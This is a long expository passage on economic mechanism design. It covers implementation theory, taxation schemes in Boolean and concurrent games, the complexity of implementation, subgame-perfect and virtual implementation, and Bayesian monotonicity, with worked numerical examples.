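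If the guards did not care whether anyone was on duty, the four combinations of their choices would form a cycle. The designer could tax the first guard for making a different choice from the second, and the second for making the same choice as the first. The game would then have no equilibrium unless the guards chose at random. This removes bad equilibria in the same way as the integer game, but like the modulo game, it leaves the guards able to settle into random choices. Taxes on separate actions could not have this effect, since each guard would choose the cheaper action. Harrenstein and colleagues leave open exactly when taxes on separate actions can remove every bad equilibrium.

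The players can sometimes remove bad equilibria themselves. The fish farm could pay the factory 9.5 to treat its waste, which would reduce the factory's cost to 0.5, less than the cost of dumping. Side payments cannot remove hard equilibria because they change only costs, but a merger can. If the two plug makers merge, one player controls both p and q and can switch both at once. Any tax on the old plug then makes the new one the only equilibrium.

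### How difficult is it to find the right taxes?

Even checking whether an outcome is an equilibrium can be difficult, because a player with 50 binary variables has about a million billion possible choices. Wooldridge and colleagues prove that this check is co-NP-complete. A single profitable deviation shows that an outcome is not an equilibrium, but there is no known short proof that an outcome is an equilibrium.

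Weak implementation is the problem of deciding whether *there exist* a taxation scheme and a good outcome from which *every* deviation is unprofitable. Problems with this pattern form the class Σ₂ᵖ, and Wooldridge and colleagues prove that weak implementation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. If each goal is a list of alternative combinations of settings, checking whether a player can reach it is easy, and the problem becomes NP-complete.

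They also state that strong implementation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and therefore no harder than weak implementation. But their proof shows only that the problem is in Σ₃ᵖ, the next class up. In the proof, the question is whether there are a taxation scheme and an outcome v such that, for every outcome v′, v is an equilibrium and v′ satisfies the objective if it is an equilibrium too. Showing that a bad v′ is not an equilibrium requires finding a deviation that benefits some player. This extends the weak problem's pattern of "there is, for every" to "there is, for every, there is".

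A better proof is unlikely to rescue the claim. Let X and Y be strings of true and false values, and consider questions of the form "does every X have a Y that makes the formula φ(X, Y) true?" These reverse the pattern of Σ₂ᵖ, and most complexity theorists believe that they do not all belong to that class. Yet any such question can be turned into a strong implementation problem with four players:

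- Players 1 and 2 each name a string X and decide whether to raise a flag. Each wants both of their choices to be the same as the other's.
- Player 3 names a string Y and calls heads or tails. Player 3 wins if player 1's flag is down, φ(X, Y) is true for player 1's X, and the call matches player 4's.
- Player 4 calls heads or tails and wants player 3 to lose.

The designer wants player 1's flag up, and there is always an equilibrium in which it is. If every X has a suitable Y, there is no equilibrium with the flag down, because player 3 can always win by changing their choices and player 4 can always prevent it by switching their call. If some X has no suitable Y, players 1 and 2 can both name that X and keep their flags down, and neither can then change anything without losing the match. Player 3 cannot win, so players 3 and 4 choose whatever is cheapest. This is an equilibrium under every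 taxation scheme. The designer can therefore strongly implement her objective exactly when every X has a suitable Y.

If strong implementation were in Σ₂ᵖ, all these reversed questions would be too, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. So unless the hierarchy collapses, strong implementation is harder than weak implementation. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2013) gives the same Σ₂ᵖ classification for players who make side payments to each other, where the question involves the same extra search.

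These results cover only equilibria without randomisation. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) shows that some questions about random choices are NEXP-complete, so in the worst case even checking a proposed answer takes exponential time. The model itself also presents a difficulty, because the utility formula of Wooldridge and colleagues only ranks outcomes and so does not determine how much tax a player would pay to avoid a 1% risk of missing their goal.

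### Taxes that depend on the past

When players meet repeatedly, the designer can also base taxes on their past actions. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) studies games with infinitely many rounds, in which the players' joint actions move the game from one state to another. Goals are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually". In one example, two robots have the goal of never crashing into each other, and the designer wants the robots to pick apples and carry them to a basket. Players still put their goals first, then try to minimize their long-run average cost per round.

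A static taxation scheme charges the same tax for the same actions in the same state. A dynamic scheme has a memory, so the tax can also depend on what happened earlier. Static taxes can weakly implement any objective that dynamic taxes can, but Hyland and colleagues prove that dynamic taxes can strongly implement some objectives that static taxes cannot.

In their example, two players both want to keep returning to either of two states. The designer permits only one of these and also forbids a third state. A static tax on the forbidden states cannot stop the players from entering them a few times. A tax of 1,000 paid once adds 1 to a player's average cost over 1,000 rounds, 0.001 over a million rounds, and nothing in the long run. A dynamic scheme can raise the taxes permanently after the first violation. Some player can then lower their long-run cost by preventing the violation, while still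 reaching their goal in the permitted state, so no equilibrium includes a violation.

Hyland and colleagues also ask which sets of strategy profiles a dynamic scheme can eliminate, so that no profile in the set remains an equilibrium. The problem can be drawn as a diagram in which each point is a profile and each arrow is a deviation that the designer wants to make profitable. An arrow is allowed only if the player who deviates does not lose a goal they had met. The designer can eliminate a finite set of profiles exactly when she can draw a finite diagram in which every profile in the set has an arrow leading out of it and every cycle of arrows includes deviations by at least two players.

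A cycle with only one player is impossible because that player would have to prefer each profile to the one before it, and also the first to the last. In a cycle with several players, each player has to gain only from their own steps, so the designer can set each player's taxes to make those steps profitable. She sees the players' actions but not their plans, so she must charge the same taxes for profiles that produce the same actions. A cycle therefore counts as complete when the same actions recur, even if the plans differ.

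An objective is strongly implementable exactly when it is weakly implementable and the designer can eliminate every bad equilibrium that the game would have without costs or taxes on actions. There are usually infinitely many bad equilibria, so the diagram test applies only if the players' strategies are limited, for example by bounded memory. Weak implementation is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed can grow as fast as 2^(2ⁿ), where n is the size of the problem. Strong implementation is at least as hard, and Hyland and colleagues conjecture that it is harder.

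The problems are easier if players care only about their average payoff and the designer has a fixed budget for subsidies. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021) shows that strong implementation in this setting is PSPACE-complete for LTL objectives, so it can be solved with polynomial memory. For a restricted class of objectives called GR(1), strong implementation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, whereas weak implementation is NP-complete.

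### Bans and sanctions

Researchers on multi-agent systems also study norms, which are rules about what agents may do. Hyland and colleagues point out that some norms can disable actions, whereas a tax can only discourage them. Disabling even one action can be enough to remove every bad equilibrium. If firm 1 can no longer use the old plug, firm 2 will use the new one to match.

Other norms leave every action possible but punish violations. Hyland and colleagues mention *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016), by Nils Bulling and Mehdi Dastani, as an example. A sanction can succeed where a tax fails if it removes something the player's goal requires. Suppose each firm's goal is to match the other and keep its licence, and any firm that uses the old plug loses its licence. When both firms use the old plug, neither meets its goal, and neither could do so by switching alone. A small tax on the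 old plug is then enough to make them switch, because they don't give up a goal they were meeting. In the only equilibrium, both firms use the new plug, keep their licences and pay no tax.

### Promises that cost nothing

An outsider who cannot ban, punish or tax anything may still be able to promise rewards. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, assume that players believe these promises and that payoffs are sums of money. They also assume that players avoid dominated strategies, but not that players reach an equilibrium.

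In their example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service. A user gets 6 from having the fast one alone and 4 from having the slow one alone. If both choose the same service, each gets half of what a lone user would get from it. The outsider wants them to choose different services, so she promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The table gives the payoffs to user 1 and user 2, including the promised payments.

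| | User 2: fast | User 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| User 1: fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| User 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

User 1 is now better off choosing the fast service and user 2 the slow one, whatever the other does. They choose different services, and the outsider pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz call an outcome k-implementable if the outsider can ensure it with promises that cost her no more than k once the players respond. For an outcome z in a finite game, the lowest possible cost is

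k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. This is zero exactly when z is already an equilibrium. Finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard if the outsider would accept any outcome from a given set.

This price is slightly too low to guarantee strong implementation in Nash equilibrium. Suppose the outsider wants both users to choose the fast service. Each would gain 1 by switching to the slow one, so she promises each of them 1 if both choose the fast one. The fast service is now dominant, but if user 2 chooses it, user 1 gets 4 either way. Because of this tie, which is like those in the second-price auction, it is still an equilibrium for user 1 to choose the slow service and user 2 the fast one. Promising each user 1.01 breaks the tie and leaves only the intended equilibrium.

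Promises also solve the plug problem if a match is worth a finite sum. If a match is worth 10, the designer can promise 11 to any firm that adopts the new plug while the other keeps the old one. Both then adopt the new plug, and she pays nothing. If the firms put their goals before money, promises fail as the tax does, because no payment would make up for losing the match.

In *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026) apply the formula to a city with a robotaxi company and a public transport operator. The city chooses target prices and routes for the company and a target frequency for public transport. It then calculates how much each operator could gain by departing from its target while the other kept to its own. If the robotaxi company could gain 8 and the transport operator 3, the city would have to pay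 11.

These gains are hard to calculate because passengers choose between the services and the taxis slow each other down. If an estimate is too low, an operator still has a reason to deviate, so Li and colleagues compute upper bounds as well as feasible solutions. In a case study of Manhattan, they find tight bounds on the payment. They also find that the main source of conflict with the city's target changes with congestion. The city pays only after checking what the operators did. An operator that departs from the target loses the payment, so the city has no fines to collect.

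The outsider must be able to observe the behaviour that she rewards. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) considers a designer who sees only some of the players' variables, so she must also ensure that she can tell whether her objective has been met. Promises can also encourage collusion. The two users get 10 in total if they choose different services as intended, but 16 if both choose the fast one. If they can make a binding agreement to share the money, they will both choose the fast service, and the outsider will have to pay 10 for a promise that was supposed to cost nothing.

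## Can goals that fail Maskin's condition be strongly implemented another way?

A designer can implement many goals that fail Maskin's condition if she assumes that players are more sensible than Nash equilibrium requires, for example that they never believe empty threats. She can also do so if she accepts reaching the goal almost always instead of always. However, these mechanisms may rely on large fines, long chains of reasoning or rare bad outcomes.

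### A contract with a challenge

Suppose a seller supplies a good that is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both can see the quality, but a court cannot. They want a contract under which the buyer always gets the good and pays what it is worth. This goal is not monotonic. When the quality rises from low to high, the buyer wants the good more, so "the buyer gets it for 10" falls in nobody's ranking. Monotonicity would therefore require the price to stay at 10, but the goal requires it to rise to 14.

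*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) works through a solution by Oliver Hart and John Moore in which the two parties move in turn.

1. The buyer reports the quality. After a report of "high", the buyer pays 14 and takes the good.
2. After a report of "low", the seller can accept it, in which case the buyer pays 10, or challenge it.
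3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer does so, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, both fines go to a third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

The buyer's response to the offer in step 3 reveals the quality of the good. The buyer pays the fine either way, so the choice is between buying the good for 6 and taking a 50% chance of getting it for free. The table shows the consequences, assuming that a seller who wins the toss values the good as much as the buyer does.

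| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer buys for 6 after a challenge | 14 − 6 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Buyer refuses after a challenge | 14/2 = 7 | 10/2 = 5 |
| Seller challenges a report of "low" | 6 + 9 = 15 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Seller accepts a report of "low" | 10 | 10 |
| Buyer reports "low" | 8 − 9 = −1 | 0 |
| Buyer reports "high" | 0 | −4 |

The first two rows leave out the fine. The seller challenges only a false report of "low", so the buyer does best by telling the truth, and nobody pays a fine.

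There is still a bad Nash equilibrium. Suppose the quality is high, but the buyer reports "low" and threatens to refuse the good at 6 after any challenge. A seller who believes the threat expects 7 − 9 = −2 from challenging, and so accepts 10. The buyer never has to carry out the threat, and neither player can gain by deviating. But the threat is empty, because after a challenge the buyer would get 8 by buying and only 7 by refusing. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires each player's plan to be a best response from every point the game could reach, including points it does not reach in equilibrium.

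The fine has to be large. With a fine of F, a seller who challenges a false report gets 6 + F instead of 10, so the seller challenges only if F is above 4. A buyer who lies and is challenged gets 8 − F, compared with 0 from honesty, so F must exceed 8 to deter the lie. At F = 3, the seller doesn't challenge, so the buyer lies and pays 10. At F = 5, the seller challenges, but the buyer lies anyway because the good costs 11 in total instead of 14. The fine must be more than twice the 4 the lie was meant to save because it also has to cancel the test's bargain price.

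### How far the method reaches

*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) showed that almost any social choice function can be implemented this way for two people with quasi-linear utility. Player 1 reports their own preferences, and player 2 can challenge the report by naming different ones. If challenged, player 1 chooses between two options that the two sets of preferences rank in opposite orders, and pays a fine either way. Player 2 receives the fine if the choice supports the challenge and pays an equal fine if it does not. If there is no challenge, the players swap roles. The method works only if the gains from lying are bounded, so that some fine exceeds them all. With more than two people, each person's preferences need to be known by only one other person.

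The options in the test need not resemble the outcome the designer wants. In one of Moore and Repullo's examples, two partners insure each other against swings in income that no court can verify. The partners tolerate more risk as they get richer, so a choice between two gambles can reveal whether a partner who asks for help really had a bad year.

This explains why monotonicity is no longer necessary. In a Nash mechanism, the whistle-blower's ranking of the agreed outcome against some alternative must differ between the true preferences and the reported ones. A sequential mechanism can instead use a change in the ranking of two other outcomes, provided that a chain of choices connects them to the agreed one. In the buyer's case, the two outcomes are "the good for 6" and "half a chance for nothing". Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, later found the exact condition for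 subgame-perfect implementation with three or more players.

When Moore and Repullo make no special assumptions, such as quasi-linear utility, the players in their mechanisms move simultaneously at each stage and may again compete to name the highest integer. Moore and Repullo call the strategy sets "unconvincingly rich" and offer these mechanisms only to show what is possible.

A more practical difficulty is that the players may agree to undo the punishments. If the seller makes a false challenge and the buyer refuses the good, they owe a third party 18 between them, so both would rather cancel the contract and keep the money. Maskin and Sjostrom give an example by Maskin and Moore in which such renegotiation defeats even a very simple mechanism. Player 1 always ranks a first, c second and b last. Player 2 ranks them c, a, b in one state and b, a, c in the other, and the goal is a in the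 first state and b in the second. Letting player 2 choose between a and b would achieve this if the choice were final. But if player 2 chooses b in the first state, both players prefer c to b and may agree to switch to it. Player 2 would then gain by choosing b, because c is player 2's first choice in that state.

With two players and quasi-linear utility, renegotiation that always restores efficiency leaves a fixed total to divide. One player's loss is the other's gain, so the designer cannot punish both, and excluding empty threats no longer helps. With three or more players, she can still fine one player and give the money to another. Even without renegotiation, Aghion and colleagues show that small doubts about the state can create an undesired equilibrium in any sequential mechanism for a goal that is not monotonic.

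### Solomon's problem with money

Solomon's goal becomes monotonic if payments are allowed. Suppose the child is worth 10 to its mother and 6 to the impostor. Bess would rather pay 8 for the child than let Anna have it only if Bess is the mother, so "child to Anna" ranks lower for her when she is the mother than when she is the impostor. A second-price auction with honest bids would give the child to the mother, but she would have to pay 6 for her own child. Glazer and Ma (1989), in *Efficient allocation of a "prize"*, found a sequential mechanism in which she pays nothing.

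Bag and Sabourian (2004) set out its rules in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*. Suppose there are two women, Anna and Bess. Anna first says whether the child is hers. If she says no, Bess gets the child. If she says yes, Bess can accept or challenge her claim. After a challenge, both women pay a small fee, say 1. Anna then bids, and Bess bids after seeing Anna's bid. Both pay what they bid, and the higher bidder gets the child, with Bess winning ties.

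If Anna is the mother, she can bid 6, and Bess would gain nothing by matching it. A challenge would only cost Bess the fee, so she accepts Anna's claim. If Bess is the mother, Anna would have to bid at least 10 to keep Bess from matching, but the child is worth only 6 to Anna. Anna would therefore bid nothing, Bess would win by also bidding nothing, and Anna would lose the fee, so she does better not to claim the child. In both cases the mother gets the child without a dispute, and neither woman pays.

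The fee must be less than the child is worth to the mother. Solomon may not know that value, so Glazer and Ma have everyone except the first claimant propose a fee and use the lowest. If the lowest is zero, the first claimant gets the prize. Bag and Sabourian point out that this fails with three claimants, because if the second and third both propose zero, neither can raise the lowest fee alone. They fix this by having the claimants propose fees in turn, ignoring zeros if anyone proposes a positive fee, and charging the winner of a dispute a second time. The revised mechanism can also distribute several identical prizes, such as research grants.

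Perry and Reny, in *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, reduce what the women must know about each other. Their mechanism requires it to be common knowledge that the person who values the prize most knows that she does. But all these solutions measure a mother's claim by her willingness to pay. *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (2022) objects that quasi-linear utility, which ignores differences in wealth, is implausible in this story. A rich impostor might outbid a poor mother. Its alternative uses only each woman's ranking of the outcomes.

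### Reaching the goal almost always

Solomon could also do without money if he were willing to take a small risk. Suppose that when Anna is the mother, he wants a lottery that gives her the child with probability 97% and each of the other three outcomes with probability 1%. A second lottery moves the 1% from "child to Bess" to "child cut". Anna prefers the first lottery if she is the mother but the second if Bess is, since an impostor would rather see the child cut than see it go to the mother. The second lottery is a test allocation, so the approximate goal is monotonic although the original is not.

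Economists call this virtual implementation. Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988, and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen in 1991, proved that it works for any goal that depends only on preferences if there are at least three players, nobody is indifferent between all the outcomes, and everyone judges lotteries by expected utility. Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof. If every outcome has some probability, the designer can always shift a little probability from one outcome to another, so any change in a player's preferences changes whether they would accept some small shift. No player has a favourite among these lotteries, because the designer can always make their best outcome slightly more likely, so the no-veto-power condition holds automatically.

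The designer must be prepared to carry out the rare outcomes. Solomon would have to cut the child in one case in a hundred, or one in a million if he made the approximation closer. Kartik and colleagues object that such outcomes can be very inefficient or unfair, however rare they are. Aghion and colleagues add that the players would want to renegotiate them even when everyone has behaved as intended, and that the method can fail if people depart slightly from expected utility. In some problems, the designer can reply by choosing a harmless test.

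### How a small fine can defeat a large lie

The short proof still relies on Maskin's integer game. In 1992, Abreu and Matsushima replaced that game with a finite mechanism that splits the decision into many small parts. A small fine for the first lie is then enough to make everyone tell the truth.

Suppose three workers know whether a job was hard, but their employer does not. The employer wants to give the whole team a week off if it was. The week off is worth 100 to each worker in either case. Avoiding an extra shift is worth 50 to each worker after a hard job and 10 after an easy one. The goal is not monotonic, because "no week off and no extra shift" does not fall in any worker's ranking if the job was hard instead of easy.

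The employer first asks each worker whether they would do an extra shift for a payment of 30, and acts on each answer with a 1% chance. A false answer costs the worker 20 if the employer acts on it, or 0.20 on average. Each worker then reports "hard" or "easy" 1,000 times. The employer picks one of these rounds at random and follows the majority in it, so a single round is worth at most 0.10 to anyone.

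A report counts as false if it contradicts what most answers about the shift imply. In the earliest round that contains a false report, everyone who reported falsely pays a fine of 0.15. Every false report, in any round, also costs 0.00001.

A false answer about the shift could save a worker at most 0.16 in fines and charges, less than the 0.20 it costs, so everyone answers honestly. Now suppose the job was easy and Ann is thinking of reporting "hard" in round 1. If she switches that one report to the truth, there are two possibilities:

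- **Somebody else lies in round 1.** Ann avoids the fine of 0.15 and loses at most 0.10.
- **Nobody else lies in round 1.** Her report would not have changed the majority, her fine is no higher than before, and she saves the small charge.

She gains either way, so nobody lies in round 1. The same argument then applies to round 2, which is now the earliest round in which anyone might lie. After 1,000 such steps, no lies remain. With a single round, the employer would have needed a fine of more than 100.

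With K rounds, the fine must be more than the value of one round, 100/K. It must also be less than the average cost of a false answer about the shift, which is 20q if the employer acts on each answer with probability q. Ignoring the tiny charge, both are possible only if

K > 5/q.

A closer approximation to the goal therefore requires a longer chain of reasoning. If the chance of an unwanted shift must fall from 1% to 0.1%, the minimum rises from about 500 rounds to about 5,000.

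Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal criticised this reliance on long chains of reasoning in 1992. In the example, if Ann expects Bob to lie throughout and Carol to be honest, her best plan is to report honestly once and then lie 999 times. Bob pays the fine, and Ann's lies help to win the week off. Ann will reject this plan only if she realises that Bob will not lie in round 1 either, and each further step of reasoning rules out lies in only one more round. If workers think only ten steps ahead, their reasoning rules out lies in rounds that determine about 1% of the decision.

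The small fine adds to the doubt, because if all three lie throughout, each pays 0.16 and gets a week worth 100. Subjects in Brown and colleagues' experiment also kept telling profitable joint lies when the expected cost was small.

Abreu and Matsushima published a reply to Glazer and Rosenthal the same year. An advantage of the mechanism is that each step removes only messages that are strictly worse than another, given the steps before it, so players don't have to guess which equilibrium the others will choose. The order of removal doesn't matter. Larger fines can shorten the chain, but in the example the designer would then have to act on the answers about the shift more often. In 1994, Abreu and Matsushima showed how to implement the goal exactly, without the rare bad outcomes, by assuming that players also avoid weakly dominated messages.

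### Relying on players to avoid dominated messages

If nobody uses dominated messages, the second-price auction can implement a goal that fails Maskin's condition. Suppose the goal is to sell the object to the bidder who values it most, at a price equal to the other bidder's value. When Ann's value is 10 and Bob's is 6, Ann should win and pay 6. If Bob's value drops to 5, "Ann wins and pays 6" does not fall in either bidder's ranking, but Ann should now pay 5, so the goal is not monotonic. The auction still implements it, since every bid other than a bidder's true value is dominated and honest bidding is the only equilibrium left.

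An undominated Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player uses a dominated message. A change of preferences that raises the outcome in everyone's ranking cannot stop a message from being a best response, but it can make that message dominated. Palfrey and Srivastava proved in 1991 that, with at least three players and no veto power, a goal can be implemented in undominated Nash equilibrium if, whenever the desired outcomes change, some player who is not indifferent between all outcomes reverses their ranking of some pair. Neither outcome in the pair has to be desirable. If nobody is ever completely indifferent, this condition excludes only goals whose desired outcomes change while everyone's preferences stay the same.

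The gain depends on players avoiding a message even when sending it would leave them no worse off, given what the others actually do. Ann's bid of 0 is such a message when Bob bids 20. Chung and Ely found that monotonicity becomes necessary again if the designer also wants the result to hold when players are slightly unsure of the state.

Rationalizability, by contrast, assumes less than Nash equilibrium, because players need not predict each other's messages correctly. A message is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others' messages, those messages are themselves best responses to some beliefs, and so on. A designer who wants every rationalizable profile to give the desired outcome therefore has more cases to rule out. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Olivier Tercieux showed in 2011 that a social choice function must then satisfy a stricter form of Maskin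 monotonicity, in which a false objection leaves the whistle-blower strictly worse off. The three-worker example meets the rationalizable standard because it uses only strict dominance, but it does so by allowing a small chance of an unwanted shift.

### Exact implementation without an integer game

Designers who are content with monotonic goals can now avoid most of these difficulties. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, assume that there are finitely many states and that the designer can use lotteries and taxes. They prove that a finite mechanism can then implement a social choice function exactly when the function is Maskin monotonic. The result holds for two or more players, even without the no-veto-power condition. It also covers every equilibrium in which players randomize their messages, and nobody pays a tax in any equilibrium.

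In their mechanism, each player reports their own preferences and, separately, everyone's preferences. The reports about oneself replace the integers. If a bad equilibrium existed, the players' reports would conflict or someone would challenge the agreed state. The designer would then use each player's report about themselves to choose between lotteries, which would make honesty about oneself strictly best. Taxes on mismatches would make the players' reports about each other honest as well. But if all the reports were honest, there would be no conflict and nothing to challenge, so the bad equilibrium cannot exist.

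This solves the problem that Jackson found with his example of a monotonic goal for which every finite mechanism has a bad random equilibrium. His example allows no taxes. With at least three players, the taxes can be arbitrarily small if the goal is monotonic before the designer adds them. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2018, Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to rationalizable messages.

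Monotonicity is still necessary, so these mechanisms cannot enforce the contract between the buyer and the seller. They can implement efficient use of a network link, which is a monotonic goal.

### Prices instead of fines

Two people can also reach an efficient decision without fines, tests or a third party. In *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022), one player sets a price for each option, with the prices adding up to zero. The other player chooses an option and pays its price to the first. If the price is negative, the first player pays the second.

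*Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two sisters, Sophia and Victoria, who have inherited a firm. Suppose they value their options as follows, and Sophia sets the prices in the last column.

| | Sophia's value | Victoria's value | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| Merge | 8 | 7 | 15 | 2 |
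| Keep | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

After paying the price, Victoria gets 5 from each option, the average of her three values. Sophia makes her indifferent in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. If Victoria strictly preferred her chosen option to some other option, Sophia could charge slightly more for the chosen one and less for the other without changing Victoria's choice.

Since Victoria gets 5 in any case, Sophia gets the total value minus 5 and wants the total to be as large as possible. Victoria must therefore choose the merger. If she chose to sell, Sophia could lower the price of the merger by a cent and raise the price of the sale by a cent, and Victoria would switch. The sisters merge the firm, Victoria pays 2, and Sophia ends up with 10.

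The efficient choice on its own is monotonic, but the exact payment is not. If Victoria's value for keeping the firm fell from 8 to 5, "merge and pay 2" would not fall in anyone's ranking, but her average value would become 4 and the price of the merger would rise to 3. The sisters therefore rely on moving in turn to reach this payment. Echenique and Núñez also prove efficiency for more players, each of whom sets prices for the next, and for some utilities that are not quasi-linear.

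The sister who sets the prices has an advantage. Funaki and colleagues reverse it by letting the other sister reject the prices and choose her favourite option for free. Victoria can then guarantee herself 8, so Sophia has to offer her 1 to accept the merger. Each sister's final payoff depends on the rules and on who sets the prices:

| | Sophia | Victoria |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection, Sophia sets prices | 10 | 5 |
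| No rejection, Victoria sets prices | 6 | 9 |
| Rejection allowed, Sophia sets prices | 7 | 8 |
| Rejection allowed, Victoria sets prices | 10 | 5 |

The firm merges in every case. If a coin toss decides who sets the prices and there is no right of rejection, the sisters get 8 and 7 on average. Each receives the average of her own values, 6 and 5 respectively, plus half of the remaining 4. With the right of rejection, they get 8.5 and 6.5 on average. This is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain that gives each player the average of what she adds to the total over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Funaki and colleagues also replace the coin toss with bidding for positions, so that the sisters receive these amounts in every equilibrium and not just on average.

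## What if players do not know each other's preferences?

Repullo's mechanism requires every player to report the whole state, so it works only if the players know one another's preferences. Mechanisms with smaller messages still rely on this assumption, but less obviously. A user of the shared link sends only a demand and a price, but to choose well, the user has to predict the others' messages. Players without this knowledge can sometimes reach an equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting their messages, but they can't do so in a single auction, where they have to bid before seeing any other bids.

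Suppose instead that each player i knows only their own type tᵢ and has beliefs about the others' types, t₋ᵢ. A strategy σᵢ assigns a message to each type. The strategies are a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every player i, type tᵢ and message mᵢ,

E[uᵢ(g(σ(t)), t) | tᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(g(mᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)), t) | tᵢ],

where E[… | tᵢ] is the average over the others' types, using the beliefs of type tᵢ. The goal f assigns an outcome, including any taxes, to each profile of types. It is incentive compatible if honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium when the designer simply applies f to the players' reports. By the revelation principle, even weak implementation requires this. When three or more players know the state, the requirement costs nothing, because the designer can ignore a lone dissenter. But if only Ann knows her value, nobody can contradict her.

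### A joint lie and a bet that exposes it

Ann and Bob each value an object at 4 or 10, with equal probability, and neither knows the other's value. Each reports 4 or 10. Whoever reports the higher value wins the object and pays the amount the other reported, and a coin toss settles ties. The designer wants the result that honest reports would give.

Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is Ann always reporting 4 and Bob always reporting 10. Bob then always wins and pays 4. If Ann's value is 10, she could match his report, but she would only get a one-in-two chance to buy the object for 10, which is all it is worth to her. If Bob's value is 4, he gains nothing from winning, but he would gain nothing from reporting honestly either. A quarter of the time, the object goes to Bob although Ann values it more.

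Ann cannot tell whether any particular report from Bob is a lie, because she doesn't know his value, but she knows that an honest Bob would report 10 only half the time. The designer can therefore let anyone who reports 10 add a bet that pays 1 if the other report is also 10 and costs 2 if it is 4. Let p be the probability that the other bidder reports 10. The table gives a bidder's expected utility.

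| Own value | Report 4 | Report 10 | Report 10 and bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3(1 − p) | 6(1 − p) | 4 − 3p |
| 4 | 0 | −3p | −2 |

A bidder with a value of 10 now always does better by reporting it. If p is below 1, the plain report of 10 beats the report of 4, and if p is 1, the bet gains 1. Each bidder therefore reports 10 at least half the time, so a bidder with a value of 4 would do worse by falsely reporting 10. Only honest reports are left, so p is ½, and nobody places the bet because it would lose 0.5 on average. Honest reporting without the bet is the only equilibrium, even if bidders can randomise.

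The mechanism must let Ann bet only if she stops reporting 4. Otherwise, she would collect her winnings from the designer and continue to lie.

### Bayesian monotonicity

Bayesian monotonicity requires every harmful joint lie to have an objection of this kind. In a deception α, each player i of type tᵢ behaves like type αᵢ(tᵢ). If f(α(t)) differs from f(t) for some profile t, there must be a player i, a type tᵢ and a function y from the others' reports to outcomes such that

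E[uᵢ(y(α₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)), t) | tᵢ] > E[uᵢ(f(α(t)), t) | tᵢ],

and, for every type t′ᵢ, writing t′ for the profile (t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ),

E[uᵢ(f(t′), t′) | t′ᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(y(t₋ᵢ), t′) | t′ᵢ].

So type tᵢ gains by objecting to the lie, but no type of player i would gain by objecting to the truth. The function y plays the same role as Maskin's test allocation. It is a function rather than a single outcome because the whistle-blower has to object without knowing the others' types.

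The condition is necessary for much the same reason as Maskin's. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium σ that gives f, but players of types t deceive by sending the messages that types α(t) would send. If this leads to a wrong outcome, strong implementation requires that some type tᵢ gain by sending another message m. Let y(t₋ᵢ) be the outcome when i sends m and the others send σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ). The first inequality then holds because tᵢ gains from m, and the second because no type of player i gains from m in the original equilibrium.

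If f is incentive compatible, the designer needs to check only deceptions that are equilibria when she applies f to the reports. In any other deception, some player gains by switching to a different report, but would not gain from that report if the other players were honest.

Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler showed in 1986 that Bayesian monotonicity is necessary for implementation. Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Implementation with Incomplete Information in Exchange Economies*, proved that with at least three people, Bayesian monotonicity and a slightly stronger form of incentive compatibility are together sufficient. Jackson (1991), in *Bayesian Implementation*, proved that in economic environments with three or more people, a collection of social choice functions is implementable exactly when it satisfies incentive compatibility, Bayesian monotonicity and a condition called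 closure.

Closure matters only if the designer would accept several functions. Suppose everyone always knows whether it is summer or winter. Each season is then a separate game, and players may follow one acceptable function in summer and another in winter. The designer must therefore accept the combination too. Saglam (2008), in *A Note on Jackson's Theorems in Bayesian Implementation*, identifies the patterns of beliefs under which every goal satisfies closure.

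Bayesian monotonicity excludes many attractive goals. In *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, Palfrey and Srivastava (1989) give an example of a goal that can be implemented in dominant strategies but not in Bayesian equilibrium. They also show that if players avoid weakly dominated strategies, the designer can implement any incentive-compatible rule, provided there are at least three players, whose preferences depend only on their own types and who are never indifferent between all outcomes. The result does not extend easily to cases where one player's information affects another's preferences.

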